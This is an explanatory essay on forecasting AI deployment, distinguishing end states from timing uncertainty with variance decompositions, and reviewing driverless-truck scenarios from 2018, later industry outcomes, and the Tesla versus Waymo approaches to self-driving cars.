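# Forecasting AI deployment when the eventual system architecture is still undecided

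## Three end states, and the difference between path and timing

Forecasting AI deployment means estimating when, and how widely, organisations will put AI systems to work, and how jobs, costs and safety will change as a result. It differs from forecasting AI capabilities, because a capable system may still go unused for years for lack of a permit, a buyer or an insurer. Governments plan training and regulation around such forecasts, and companies use them to decide what to build. A forecast is usually a date, or AI's share of some market by a date.

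One question of this kind is how many people will drive heavy trucks in the United States in 2036. The nearest official figures are in *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, a page in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations. It lists 2,235,100 jobs in 2024 and projects 2,324,400 in 2034, a rise of 4%. The page does not mention self-driving trucks.

Now suppose we also knew that trucks would be able to drive themselves on American highways from 2031. We still wouldn't know how many truck drivers there would be in 2036. Legislators might require a licensed driver in every cab, in which case the number would hardly change. Freight companies might instead empty the cabs and pay people in control rooms to supervise ten trucks each. Or the trucks might need no supervision, and companies would not build control rooms.

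More careful forecasts leave the same gap. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of its yearly report on electric vehicles, cites an estimate that up to a quarter of trucks sold for hub-to-hub freight (runs between depots) in the United States, Europe and China could be autonomous by 2035. That figure is an upper limit and covers only new sales in one part of trucking. It also leaves out how many people would support each autonomous truck, which anyone counting jobs needs to know.

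### Three end states

An end state is the lasting division of work between people and AI that a deployment settles into. A company testing a truck it means to run with no one on board will often keep a safety driver in the seat for a while, but this is a stage on the way to the end state, however long it takes.

In the end state called human plus assistant, a person does the task, or is responsible for it at every moment, with AI help. A trucker watches the road while software holds the lane and the distance to the car ahead. A customer-service worker reads a reply the software suggested, changes a line and sends it.

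In remote supervision, nobody is on site, and people watch or help several systems at once from a distance. A truck drives with an empty cab, and a control room operator responsible for a dozen trucks tells it how to get around a closed lane. In office work, the distance comes more from divided attention than from physical separation. One worker monitors thirty chatbot conversations and steps in when one goes wrong.

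Full autonomy means that the system finishes the task without needing a person while it runs. The truck finds its own way round the closed lane, or parks safely if it can't. The customer-service software takes a complaint, checks the order, refunds the money and closes the case with nobody on shift. People still write the refund policy beforehand and may audit a sample of cases later, since the definition covers only the running of the task.

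Besides headcount, the three end states differ in how long vehicles can run and what operators spend money on. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, federal rules allow a long-haul driver at most 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour shift, followed by at least 10 hours off. Unless the rules change, a truck with one driver aboard therefore stands still for much of the day, however good its software is. A truck with no one aboard doesn't need these breaks, and the IEA sees much of the business case for autonomous freight there. In an ordinary taxi, the driver accounts for more than half of the cost, according to the IEA, whereas a robotaxi operator spends more on sensors, computers, maintenance and control centres.

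Even in the human-plus-assistant end state, the effect on jobs varies by occupation. A trucker can drive only one truck at a time, so each moving truck still needs a driver. A customer-service worker with good software may handle twice as many conversations an hour, and her employer may hire fewer people even though a person still sends every reply.

One occupation can also split between end states. The IEA expects runs between depots to be automated first, while complicated and variable routes, such as city deliveries, limit autonomous trucks over the next decade. *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a leaflet from the self-driving truck developer Torc, counts about 400,000 long-haul drivers among 3.3 million American truck drivers. Driverless trucks on highways could coexist for a long time with human drivers in cities, so forecasters have to specify which part of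 the work they mean.

Most forecasts about driving use a different vocabulary, from SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

At Level 2 the software steers and controls speed, and the driver must supervise it constantly. According to a public chart in SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, treats anyone who is expected to pay attention as still driving. Level 2 is thus human plus assistant. The IEA found Level 2 in around half of new cars sold in 2025, up from less than 1% ten years earlier.

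At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set limits, such as one city or certain roads, without relying on a person to take over. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces an older wording, in which the system keeps driving "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately" to a request to intervene. Robotaxis work at this level, and by the IEA's count about 8,000 were running in around 20 cities in 2025. Level 3, where the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request, is still very rare.

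SAE's levels describe the driving system, not the staff who support it, so remote supervision has no level of its own. SAE added two kinds of remote support when it revised the standard in 2021, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle that still drives itself. In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes, and CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) notes that SAE does not count this as automated driving. A truck that needs advice every ten minutes and a truck that needs it once a year can both be Level 4, although the first needs a busy control room and the second is close to full autonomy. A forecast of "Level 4 trucks by 2032" therefore covers two end states, remote supervision and full autonomy. A truck that someone steers remotely for the whole trip still has a driver, so for counting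 jobs it belongs with human plus assistant, even if the cab is empty.

Office work has no scale like SAE's. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a ranking of occupations by their exposure to AI, and TechInformed reported that customer-service representatives and web developers were among the 206 occupations in the top group. Occupations rank higher when AI can "assist with or complete" more of their tasks. Assisting and completing belong to different end states, and a high rank is compatible with all three customer-service arrangements above.

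### Path uncertainty and timing uncertainty

Path uncertainty is about which end state will prevail, while timing uncertainty is about when a given end state will arrive or how fast it will spread. The IEA's chapter gives an example of timing uncertainty. Estimates of the world's robotaxi fleet in 2035 range from 700,000 to 3 million vehicles, probably concentrated in 40 to 80 cities. Driverless taxis are in service in all of these estimates, which differ by a factor of about four in how many there are. How many people will work in the control centres is a question about the path, which a count of vehicles does not settle.

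End states are easy to confuse with stages. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and both from when society measurably changes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. The gap between stages can be large. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the paper discusses, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

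End states are mutually exclusive, unlike stages, which follow one another. If highway trucking settles on a human driver plus an assistant, there is no date at which drivers leave the cab. A forecaster who gives that outcome a 40% chance can leave it out, so that her date means "if it happens at all", or count it as "never", which pushes her median date far into the future. If she gives only a date, readers can't tell which she did.

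The remedy is a conditional forecast, which states its condition in the form "if this happens, then that, with this probability or value". Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts of this kind, with conditions tied to choices that governments can make, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

Some well-known forecasts are already conditional, though few readers treat them that way. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), which covers 2025 to 2035, the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls its figures "a potential scenario" and assumes that technology will progress much as it has in the past. Under the bureau's method, if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, output would rise and employment would stay the same, while uneven gains would shift employment between industries.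 The bureau has no data to estimate how uneven the gains would be, and it judged any adjustment too speculative. It adds that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than before. Its projection of 4.3% more jobs in transportation and material moving by 2035 is therefore conditional on something close to one path, on which most trucks keep their drivers.

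Forgetting the condition leads to circular arguments. Torc's leaflet lists rising demand for drivers, with over 240,000 openings a year, among its reasons why automation will not replace truckers. That number is very close to the bureau's figure of 237,600 openings a year, many of which only replace people who leave the occupation. If Torc's number comes from a similar projection, it is already based on the assumption that automation will not replace truckers, which is the claim the leaflet uses it to support.

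To get from conditional forecasts to one overall forecast, a forecaster needs path weights. A path weight is the probability that she gives to one end state, and the weights add up to one. The mixture forecast is the average of the conditional forecasts, each counted according to its weight. With $p_k(y)$ for the forecast distribution of some quantity $y$ on path $k$, and $w_k$ for that path's weight, it reads

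$$f(y)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)$$

*Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis* (2026) gives the same formula for scenario forecasting in economics and business, where "mixture weights" and "scenario probabilities" mean the same thing.

The forecast within a scenario and the weight given to that scenario rest on different evidence. Someone forecasting the spread of driverless trucks, assuming regulators allow them, can work from vehicle prices, wages and how quickly companies replace old trucks. The weight given to regulators allowing them is mostly a judgement about politics, insurers and public reaction to accidents. That may be why people often publish scenarios without weights, as with the six scenarios for driverless trucks from 2018.

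### How much of the uncertainty comes from the path

Once the weights exist, a forecaster can measure how much of her uncertainty concerns the path. Variance is the usual yardstick: the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. (The standard deviation is its square root.) Write $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the mean and standard deviation of the quantity $Y$ on path $k$, and $\mu$ for the overall mean. Then

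$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu=\sum_k w_k\mu_k$$

The total variance equals the average variance within paths plus the variance between the path means. This holds because an outcome's deviation from the overall mean is its deviation from its own path's mean plus that path mean's deviation from the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because deviations from a path's mean average to zero within that path. In a deployment forecast, the within-path variance includes timing uncertainty and ordinary noise such as recessions, and the between-path variance is the path uncertainty.

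The formula is old, and other fields use it routinely. Weather forecasters apply it when they blend several models, as in *Probabilistic forecasting of temperature*. David Draper's 1995 analysis of oil prices, which *A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) revisits, used 12 economic scenarios with 10 models in each. About 40% of the variance lay between scenarios, another 40% between the models within a scenario, and 20% inside single models, so an analyst who had picked one scenario and one model would typically have reported about a fifth of the total variance. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues apply a related decomposition to the answers of expert panels in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

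Climate scientists go further and repeat the split for every year. *Machine learning for weather and climate are worlds apart* (2020) does this for global temperature, using 20 models and six scenarios, and separates natural climate variability, disagreement between models, and differences between scenarios. It weights the scenarios equally, so someone who thought one scenario much more likely than the rest would get a different split.

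The year matters just as much for trucks, as a small example with invented numbers shows. The example follows the share of truck driving done by a person aboard, on two equally likely paths. The share stays at exactly 1 on the assistant path and falls at an uncertain speed on the driverless path. The driverless path includes both remote supervision and full autonomy, since the cab is empty in both.

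| Year | Assistant path: mean | Driverless path: mean (standard deviation) | Average variance within paths | Variance between path averages | Part due to the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 0.97 (0.05) | 0.00125 | 0.000225 | about 15% |
| 2036 | 1 | 0.60 (0.20) | 0.02 | 0.04 | about 67% |
| 2046 | 1 | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.005 | 0.16 | about 97% |

In the 2036 row, the variance is 0 within the assistant path and 0.04 (0.2 squared) within the driverless path, for an average of 0.02. Each path's mean is 0.2 away from the overall mean of 0.8, so the variance between paths is 0.04. The total variance is 0.06, two thirds of which is variance between paths.

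In 2028 hardly any cabs are empty on either path, and most of the uncertainty is about how quickly the first driverless trucks enter service. By 2046 the rollout on the driverless path is nearly over, so its speed matters little, but the two paths differ widely in how many cabs are empty. Research on timing is therefore most useful for forecasting the early years. If better data on production and costs halved the standard deviation on the driverless path, the overall standard deviation would shrink by about 40% in 2028, 13% in 2036 and about 1% in 2046. For the later years a forecaster would do better to look for signposts, meaning observable events that should shift the path weights, such as a law that requires a driver in the cab.

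The average in this example is also misleading. The mixture forecast for 2046 has a mean of 0.6, but the share is 1 on the assistant path, and on the driverless path 0.6 lies four standard deviations above the mean. A training agency that prepared for 0.6 would be preparing for an outcome that is almost impossible under the forecast. It would learn more from the two conditional forecasts and their weights.

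The split between path and timing depends on the weights. If the driverless path gets a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.5, uncertainty about the path accounts for only 29% of the variance in 2036. If it gets 0.1, uncertainty about the path accounts for 78%, although the total variance is then much smaller. The effect is asymmetric because all the timing uncertainty in this example is on the driverless path. A forecaster who is confident that driverless trucks are coming is therefore mostly uncertain about when they will arrive, while a sceptic is mostly uncertain about whether they will arrive at all.

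The number of paths a forecaster needs depends on the quantity being forecast. Remote supervision and full autonomy have the same number of people aboard, so a forecast of that number can treat them as one path. A forecast of control-room staff has to separate them, because remote supervision requires such staff, while full autonomy and human plus assistant require none.

Some quantities don't depend on the path. Torc's leaflet includes a forecast that American trucks will carry 13.99 billion tons in 2035, up from 11.27 billion in 2024. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mean is 14 billion tons and the standard deviation 1 billion on both paths. The variance between paths is then zero, and all the uncertainty is about freight demand. An engineer planning road repairs from the tonnage doesn't need to know which path trucking will take, but a truck stop owner does, because meal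 sales depend on how many people are aboard the trucks.

Tonnage is never completely independent of the path. Cheaper driverless freight might draw some loads away from the railways. If that raised the mean on the driverless path to 14.4 billion tons, the path would account for just under 4% of the variance in tonnage.

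## Driverless trucks: six scenarios from 2018 and what followed

In 2018, forecasts of job losses among American truck drivers tended to be a single large number. When an interviewer for Penn Today's *Science fiction or the future of trucking?* mentioned estimates of 1.5 to 3 million lost jobs, Steve Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, said he expected something like "a couple hundred thousand". The study behind his estimate, *Driverless?* (Viscelli, 2018), came out soon afterwards. In it he described six ways freight companies might use self-driving trucks, and then asked which jobs would be lost.

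He had spent a year talking to engineers, truck makers, venture capitalists, drivers, unions and technology companies, including Uber and the start-up Peloton Technology. He preferred scenarios to extrapolating a trend because the technology was new, the industry was complicated, and online shopping was changing it at the same time. He also warned against imagining new technology in an otherwise unchanged world. He called this the Jetsons fallacy, after the 1962 cartoon in which a family with a flying car and a robot maid still lives like an idealised 1950s household. For example, Walmart placed its stores within a day's round trip of a distribution centre because drivers have to sleep. With driverless trucks, it could run fewer centres, farther apart, which a forecaster who only removed the drivers from today's trips would miss.

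### The six scenarios

In a human–human platoon, a wireless link lets the front truck control the speed and braking of the truck behind, while both drivers still steer. The trucks can then drive less than 70 feet apart, which saves fuel by reducing wind resistance. In a human–drone platoon, one driver leads one or more trucks with nobody in them.

Under "autopilot", the driver handles loading and city streets, then sleeps in the bunk while software drives the highway. In highway automation with remote operation, nobody is in the cab. Software drives the highway, and an operator at a workstation steers through local streets. In exit-to-exit automation, a local driver takes the trailer to a "truck port", a lot beside the interstate, and a driverless tractor hauls it to another port near the destination. In facility-to-facility automation, trucks drive themselves between warehouses without using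 ports, because many warehouses are close to an exit, on industrial roads that software may be able to handle.

| Scenario | Who drives on the highway | Who drives on local streets | End state on the highway | Viscelli's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human platoon | A driver in every truck | The same drivers | Human plus assistant | Possible within months, few drawbacks |
| Human–drone platoon | One driver for several trucks | Local drivers | Between human plus assistant and remote supervision | Few technical hurdles, good for job quality, little interest from developers |
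| Highway automation with remote operation | Software | Remote drivers | Remote supervision | Least likely |
| Autopilot | Software, with the driver asleep | The same driver | No clear match | Highly undesirable |
| Exit-to-exit | Software | Local drivers | Remote supervision or full autonomy | Most likely |
| Facility-to-facility | Software | Software | Remote supervision or full autonomy | Likely later, in some places |

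The match with the three end states is loose because Viscelli sorted his scenarios by where on the route a truck needs a person, while the end states depend on how closely someone watches the truck. The leader of a human–drone platoon is on the road and responsible for every truck at every moment, as in the human plus assistant end state, but one person moves several loads. In the autopilot scenario, the driver is aboard but off duty. The exit-to-exit scenario does not specify whether anyone in a control room watches the trucks. Viscelli mentioned control centres there only as a possible way to rescue trucks from bad weather or confusing situations.

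Exit-to-exit ranked as the most likely scenario mainly because software would handle only the easiest part of the driving. Most of the people Viscelli interviewed thought that safe, reliable local driving was still decades away. Local drivers and port staff would also keep the tasks that software can't do, such as coupling trailers, fuelling and inspections. The economics looked good too, because a truck that needs no sleep could do about twice the work, and developers expected the equipment to add less than 20% to the price of a tractor, provided that sensors became much cheaper.

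He also counted it as evidence that developers were aiming for it, and named Uber and another start-up, Embark. This is weaker evidence because, by his own account, Uber had shut down its truck unit that summer, before the study appeared.

### From 2.1 million drivers to 294,000 jobs

The alarming forecasts treated nearly all of the country's 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers as replaceable. For each part of the industry, Viscelli asked whether software could handle the roads, whether it would pay to separate the driving from the driver's other work, and whether companies could get past obstacles such as the damage an accident would do to their brand. He ruled out local delivery because of the roads, and specialised haulage, such as tankers and oversized loads, because of the other work. That left truckload drivers, who take a full trailer straight from one customer to another, and "linehaul"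 drivers, who run between the terminals of parcel companies and of less-than-truckload companies. Less-than-truckload companies combine several customers' freight in one trailer.

No dataset gave the number of these drivers, so he estimated it from revenue. The 86 largest carriers of ordinary dry freight earned $30.5 billion from it, which at about $174,000 per driver implies 175,000 drivers. Refrigerated freight brought in $7.6 billion at $209,000 per driver, which adds 36,000 drivers and brings the truckload total to 211,000. Less-than-truckload companies earned $33.7 billion at $266,000 per driver, which implies 127,000 drivers. He assumed that 40% of them, or 51,000, drive between terminals. For parcels, he counted about 32,000 tractors that UPS and FedEx did not seem to need for other freight. Together these make 294,000, or 14% of 2.1 million.

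Some inputs to the 294,000 estimate are uncertain. Linehaul drivers made up 45% of drivers at some less-than-truckload companies and 20–25% at others. If the average were 25%, the estimate would fall by 19,000 jobs. About 9,000 of the parcel tractors may only shuttle freight to airports. The estimate also covers only large companies, since Viscelli thought they would automate first. He expected that some smaller carriers might go out of business as a result, but the estimate excludes their drivers.

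He also expected new jobs, perhaps more than would be lost. More than 100,000 drivers would shuttle trailers to and from truck ports, and delivery work would grow. He worried about the pay. In the closest existing job, hauling containers from seaports, employees earned about $35,000 a year and contractors under $29,000, before taxes, and drivers averaged 59 hours a week. Less-than-truckload drivers on long routes earned about $69,000. Much of the growth in delivery work would happen in any scenario because it comes from online shopping, but the truck-port jobs depend on companies building truck ports.

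### The same jobs under other scenarios

The figure of 294,000 is a forecast that depends on exit-to-exit trucks spreading and some facility-to-facility service following. Viscelli did not repeat the calculation for the other scenarios, but we can make rough estimates from his descriptions if we hold freight constant and apply each scenario to the same 294,000 jobs.

Human–human platoons would remove none of the 294,000 jobs. Autopilot would remove none directly, but a truck that keeps rolling while its driver sleeps would carry more loads, so companies might need fewer drivers. Human–drone platoons would remove half the jobs, 147,000, with one driverless truck behind each leader, and about 220,000 with three. Exit-to-exit would remove all 294,000 but create 100,000 truck-port jobs, for a net loss of about 194,000. Facility-to-facility service on every route would remove all 294,000 and create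 no port jobs, and it could also reach drivers in companies' private fleets. For remote operation, Viscelli guessed that tasks taking up perhaps 90% of a long-haul truckload driver's time could disappear. That would remove 190,000 of the 211,000 truckload jobs and leave 21,000 people steering from an office.

The choice of scenario can change the estimate by almost 300,000 jobs, while uncertainty about linehaul shares and parcel tractors changes it by tens of thousands. Better data on carriers would have reduced only the smaller source of uncertainty.

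The exit-to-exit figure also leaves out control-room staff. Suppose each driverless truck does the work of two drivers, so that 147,000 trucks replace 294,000 people, and that the trucks run day and night. If one person can watch ten trucks, the industry needs 14,700 people on duty at any moment. A week has 168 hours, so covering each post takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours, or roughly 62,000 jobs. If one person can watch a hundred trucks, the industry needs only about 6,000 jobs. With the same number of trucks on the road, control rooms would replace about a fifth of the lost jobs in the first case and about 2 percent in the second.

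### Platooning and Peloton

Viscelli thought human–human platooning could begin by the end of 2018. Peloton, the leading American developer, had first promised a launch in 2017 and then moved its target to the end of 2018. It did bring a product to market. According to IEEE Spectrum, its Platoon Pro system controlled the following truck's speed and braking while a driver steered.

Platoons with a driver in both trucks save little money because they cut only fuel costs. In a 2013 test of Peloton's system on a Utah highway, the rear truck used 10% less fuel and the front truck 4.5% less. Viscelli put fuel at 30% or more of many carriers' costs, so an average fuel saving of about 7% comes to roughly 2% of total costs, and only while the trucks are linked. CCJ's column *Don’t count truck platooning out just yet* describes the uneven split in savings as a basic weakness unless one company runs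 both trucks, and adds that other motorists tend to cut in between them.

Daimler, which had tested platoons for years, gave up on them just as Viscelli's study came out. In autumn 2018, its head of trucks said that savings on the newest, most streamlined trucks were lower than hoped. In January 2019, the company said it saw "no business case", according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Peloton CEO* (2019). Gehm (2022), in Truck & Off-Highway Engineering's *Platooning still promising for trucking*, gives a second reason, which is that platoons were hard to form and hold together. Whenever one broke up, the trucks had to accelerate to reconnect, which used up part of the saving.

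Josh Switkes, Peloton's founder, disagreed. He told Heavy Duty Trucking that fuel savings on public roads were higher than in the company's own track tests, and that the 18 states that allowed platoons carried most of the country's freight. He attributed the savings to Peloton's control software and its remote supervision of platoons, much of it patented. In July 2019 he nevertheless changed the product. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the new system would let a single driver move two trucks. The lead truck would transmit all its throttle, brake and steering inputs, and the rear truck would combine them with data from its own sensors to follow with nobody driving.

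Peloton had moved from human–human to human–drone platooning, which Viscelli had called its obvious next step and thought best for workers. Removing the second driver greatly improves the economics. But the company ceased operations in 2021, and Gehm reads the closure as another sign that platooning had lost its promise.

Locomation, a Pittsburgh start-up that also had an automated truck follow one with a human driver, ran short of money next. Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck Startup Locomation Laying Off Employees* reported in February 2023 that most of Locomation's 80 or so staff were leaving because it could not raise more capital. Its chief executive denied that it was closing and told Lockridge (2023), in *Locomation*, that the cuts were mostly outside engineering and that 200-mile test runs were continuing.

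### Remote driving and Starsky

Starsky Robotics, founded in 2015, pursued the scenario Viscelli ranked last. Its trucks would drive themselves on the highway, and remote drivers would take over for the first and last mile. In FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics sees truckers as essential to future of driverless trucking*, co-founder Stefan Seltz-Axmacher described this as moving drivers to an office near their families. He planned to have 25 driverless trucks by 2020. At the time, Starsky had three, along with an ordinary trucking business that ran 36 trucks to bring in revenue. In June 2019 it ran a truck on a public highway with nobody inside. A $20 million funding round collapsed that November, and the company closed in March 2020 (Crowe, 2020, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*).

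Viscelli had doubted remote operation because trucks might lose their wireless signal, workstations would be expensive, and dock workers would have to take over the driver's chores. Seltz-Axmacher's account is mostly about investors. He blamed timing above all, since a freight recession and disappointing technology share offerings had cooled the market. He also wrote that investors disliked Starsky's plan to run the trucks itself. FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure* quotes his complaint that they would rather back a $1 billion business with a 90% margin than a $5 billion business with a 50% margin, although the second would earn far more. He said investors also couldn't see the value of safety engineering, while rivals impressed them with trucks that sometimes changed lanes by themselves.

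Starsky's founder had reasons to blame his backers, but he also acknowledged the technology's limits. In an interview with Park, the equipment editor of Heavy Duty Trucking, he said that it would have taken perhaps two more years of work to drive the same eight-mile stretch unmanned all day, every day. The software had difficulty with rain, hail and heavy traffic. Starsky planned to let early trucks wait at rest stops for 10 to 15 hours a day until conditions improved, and they would still match the 450 miles a typical truck covers. This also weakens part of the case for exit-to-exit trucking, because early driverless trucks that have to wait out bad conditions save the driver's wages but don't do twice the work.

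### Aurora, Kodiak and the highway

Viscelli gave a timeline that he called the most aggressive he could realistically envision. Counting from 2018, pilots would begin by 2021. Between 2021 and 2025, a few advanced fleets would run between truck ports on Interstate 10 in the Southwest. Several thousand trucks would be at work by 2028, and driverless service would largely replace long-haul truckload drivers sometime between 2033 and 2043. He thought a significant effect on jobs was unlikely within ten years.

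The first part of this held up fairly well. Aurora Innovation, which develops driving systems for trucks made by other companies, planned to go driverless by the end of 2024 but didn't launch until spring 2025, when it began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston. The launch was just inside Viscelli's window and in Texas, though not on Interstate 10. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's maker. The software still did the driving, but paying the observer eliminated any savings on wages.

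Kodiak AI, Aurora's main rival on this path, was further behind on highways. At the end of October 2026, Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Kodiak had an agreement covering 75 trucks and a new freight route in Texas, but that its driverless highway launch was still only planned. That same month, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150% above its late-2026 level, and Volvo and its partners had launched service in Texas. Reaching several thousand trucks by 2028 would take much faster growth than Kodiak's 75-truck agreement.

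California did not lift its ban on testing autonomous vehicles heavier than 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026, and in August it gave the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel and that the trucks may use roads with limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between destinations. Kodiak started with a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Interstate 10, the corridor where Viscelli expected driverless freight to begin, ends in greater Los Angeles, so it cannot fully open to driverless trucks until California allows more than testing.

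On 5 August the California branch of the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, asked a court in Alameda County to repeal the rules. They argue that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles avoided its duty to study and publish the economic effects of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the danger to other road users. Because the complaint is about procedure, the department could presumably do the study and issue the rules again if the union wins, so the suit is more likely to delay deployment than to change the form it takes.

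The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of heavy-truck drivers for 2024 is slightly higher than Viscelli's 2.1 million. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but there is no sign of the collapse in jobs predicted in 2018 headlines.

### What the ranking left out

Viscelli's best decision was to divide the occupation by route, which made it fairly clear where driverless trucks would start and why most drivers would not notice for years. His worst forecast was for human–human platooning. The technology was ready, as he said, but it saved too little money. He had asked whether driverless trucks would be profitable but did not ask the same about platooning's fuel savings.

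Viscelli ranked his scenarios in words such as "likely" and "least likely", so readers can't calculate an expected number of lost jobs from them. If a reader in 2018 had put 50% on exit-to-exit, 20% on human–drone platoons of two trucks, and 30% on a driver staying in every cab, her probability-weighted forecast would have been 176,000 lost jobs, before counting new ones. With 80% on exit-to-exit and 20% on drivers staying, it would have been 235,000. Viscelli wrote that he was not predicting exactly how companies would use the trucks, but in his summary he compares the exit-to-exit figure of 294,000 with 2.1 million, which makes a number that depends on one scenario look like the forecast.

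Viscelli would also have needed a complete list of scenarios to attach weights to them. None of the six covers a driver alone in a truck with better assistance, because he left out technology that would not eliminate many jobs. That outcome is still a serious possibility. In the week Daimler gave up on platoons, it launched a truck with automated steering and speed control as standard and announced road tests of Level 4 trucks for later that year. Each kind of freight would need its own weights, because Viscelli expected different kinds to end up using different systems.

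Company failures would have been a poor guide to which path was right. Embark was on the path Viscelli favoured, and it too collapsed. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomous Trucking Hits Rocky Road* reported that Embark had laid off about 70% of its staff. SAE International's *Autonomous trucking hits rocky road* (2023) quoted a March 2023 message in which Embark's chief executive wrote that capital markets had "turned their backs on pre-revenue companies". Starsky, Locomation and Embark were on three different paths and all ran out of willing investors, so their failures mostly reflect financing conditions between 2019 and 2023.

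Forecasters would have learned more from measurements on the road. For platoons, the useful figure was the fuel that new trucks saved in ordinary traffic, including the time they spent apart, and Daimler had it by the autumn of 2018. For empty cabs, Starsky used a good measure, the number of consecutive trips on which the safety driver never had to do anything. A long run makes it more likely that the next trip needs nobody aboard. For autopilot, the sign to watch for is a federal rule that counts hours in the bunk of a self-driving truck as rest, because without it the legal limit on the driver's hours still limits the truck. PACCAR's request to Aurora points to another sign, whether the truck's manufacturer agrees to leave the driver's seat empty, which is missing from Viscelli's list of obstacles.

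## Passenger cars: improving driver assistance or building driverless from the start

Companies have taken two routes towards cars that need no driver. Tesla started from driver assistance. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system is Level 2 because the driver must watch the road, and Tesla keeps improving the software in the hope that eventually nobody will have to. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, built a system that does all the driving within a limited area. It runs the system as a taxi service and adds areas over time.

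Either route can stall before driverless cars become widespread. If driver assistance keeps improving but never becomes reliable enough to work unsupervised, private cars will still need a human driver alongside the assistant. If driverless taxis work but remain expensive to expand, they will operate in a few dozen cities while people elsewhere keep driving. A forecast of "self-driving cars by 2035" could mean either outcome or much wider deployment.

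### The case for each route

Tesla's case rests on data, cost and generality. The data argument is that a larger fleet encounters rare events more often. Suppose a sofa falls off a trailer at a junction once in every 10 million miles driven. Waymo's cars cover about 3.9 million miles a week, so they would encounter this roughly every two and a half weeks. A million private cars, each driving 200 miles a week with the software on, would encounter it 20 times a week. The owners pay for the cars and the fuel, so the data costs Tesla little.

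Tesla keeps costs down by relying on cameras and leaving out lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Selling a system while it is still imperfect also brings in money during development. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a survey of people who work in the industry, gives the cost argument some support. Its respondents thought that developing and testing software might cost four to seven times as much for robotaxis and driverless trucks as for lower levels of automation. They expected a robotaxi for city streets to need more than $3 billion of software investment before it was ready for the market.

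The generality argument is that software that has learned to drive anywhere needs little preparation for a new city. Older systems used separate programs to spot pedestrians, read traffic lights and plan a path. Tesla and some start-ups now use "end-to-end" systems, in which one large neural network turns sensor data into steering commands. According to McKinsey, cars with these systems can drive more easily in places where they haven't been tested. About a third of the experts thought this approach would cut development costs by 10 to 20%, and another third expected a bigger saving.

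In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* made the opposite case, arguing that cameras are not enough, because lidar gives precise distances and radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The company also keeps detailed maps, which leave the onboard computer more capacity to process whatever has changed on the road. Like its rivals, Waymo has moved towards fewer, larger models, but a separate safety system checks every path the main system proposes and blocks those that break a traffic law or risk a collision.

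In the last of the ten lessons, Waymo calls improving a Level 2 system until it can drive alone "a false summit". It argues that a person at the wheel smooths over difficulties without noticing, so supervised miles hide the situations that matter most. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reports Tesla's figure of about 5 million miles between major collisions for North American customers using its supervised system. That figure reflects the software and an attentive driver together. To learn how the software would do alone, Tesla would have to know what would have happened each time the driver took over, which it can only estimate by simulation.

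Waymo has an interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour the company with the most driverless miles. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Only Waymo can check that claim, but most of the experts McKinsey surveyed also expected hybrids, such as a neural network that proposes a path and conventional software that checks it. Only 22% expected purely end-to-end systems to dominate, and the share fell below 10% for uses above Level 3.

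### Forecasts since 2017

RethinkX, a think tank, made the boldest forecast. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020–2030* (2017), James Arbib and Tony Seba predicted that by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval, driverless electric cars owned by fleets would provide 95% of the passenger miles travelled in the United States. The number of cars on American roads would fall from 247 million to 44 million. They argued that a fleet car running all day would spread its cost over so many miles that a ride would be several times cheaper than owning a new car, and households would stop buying cars.

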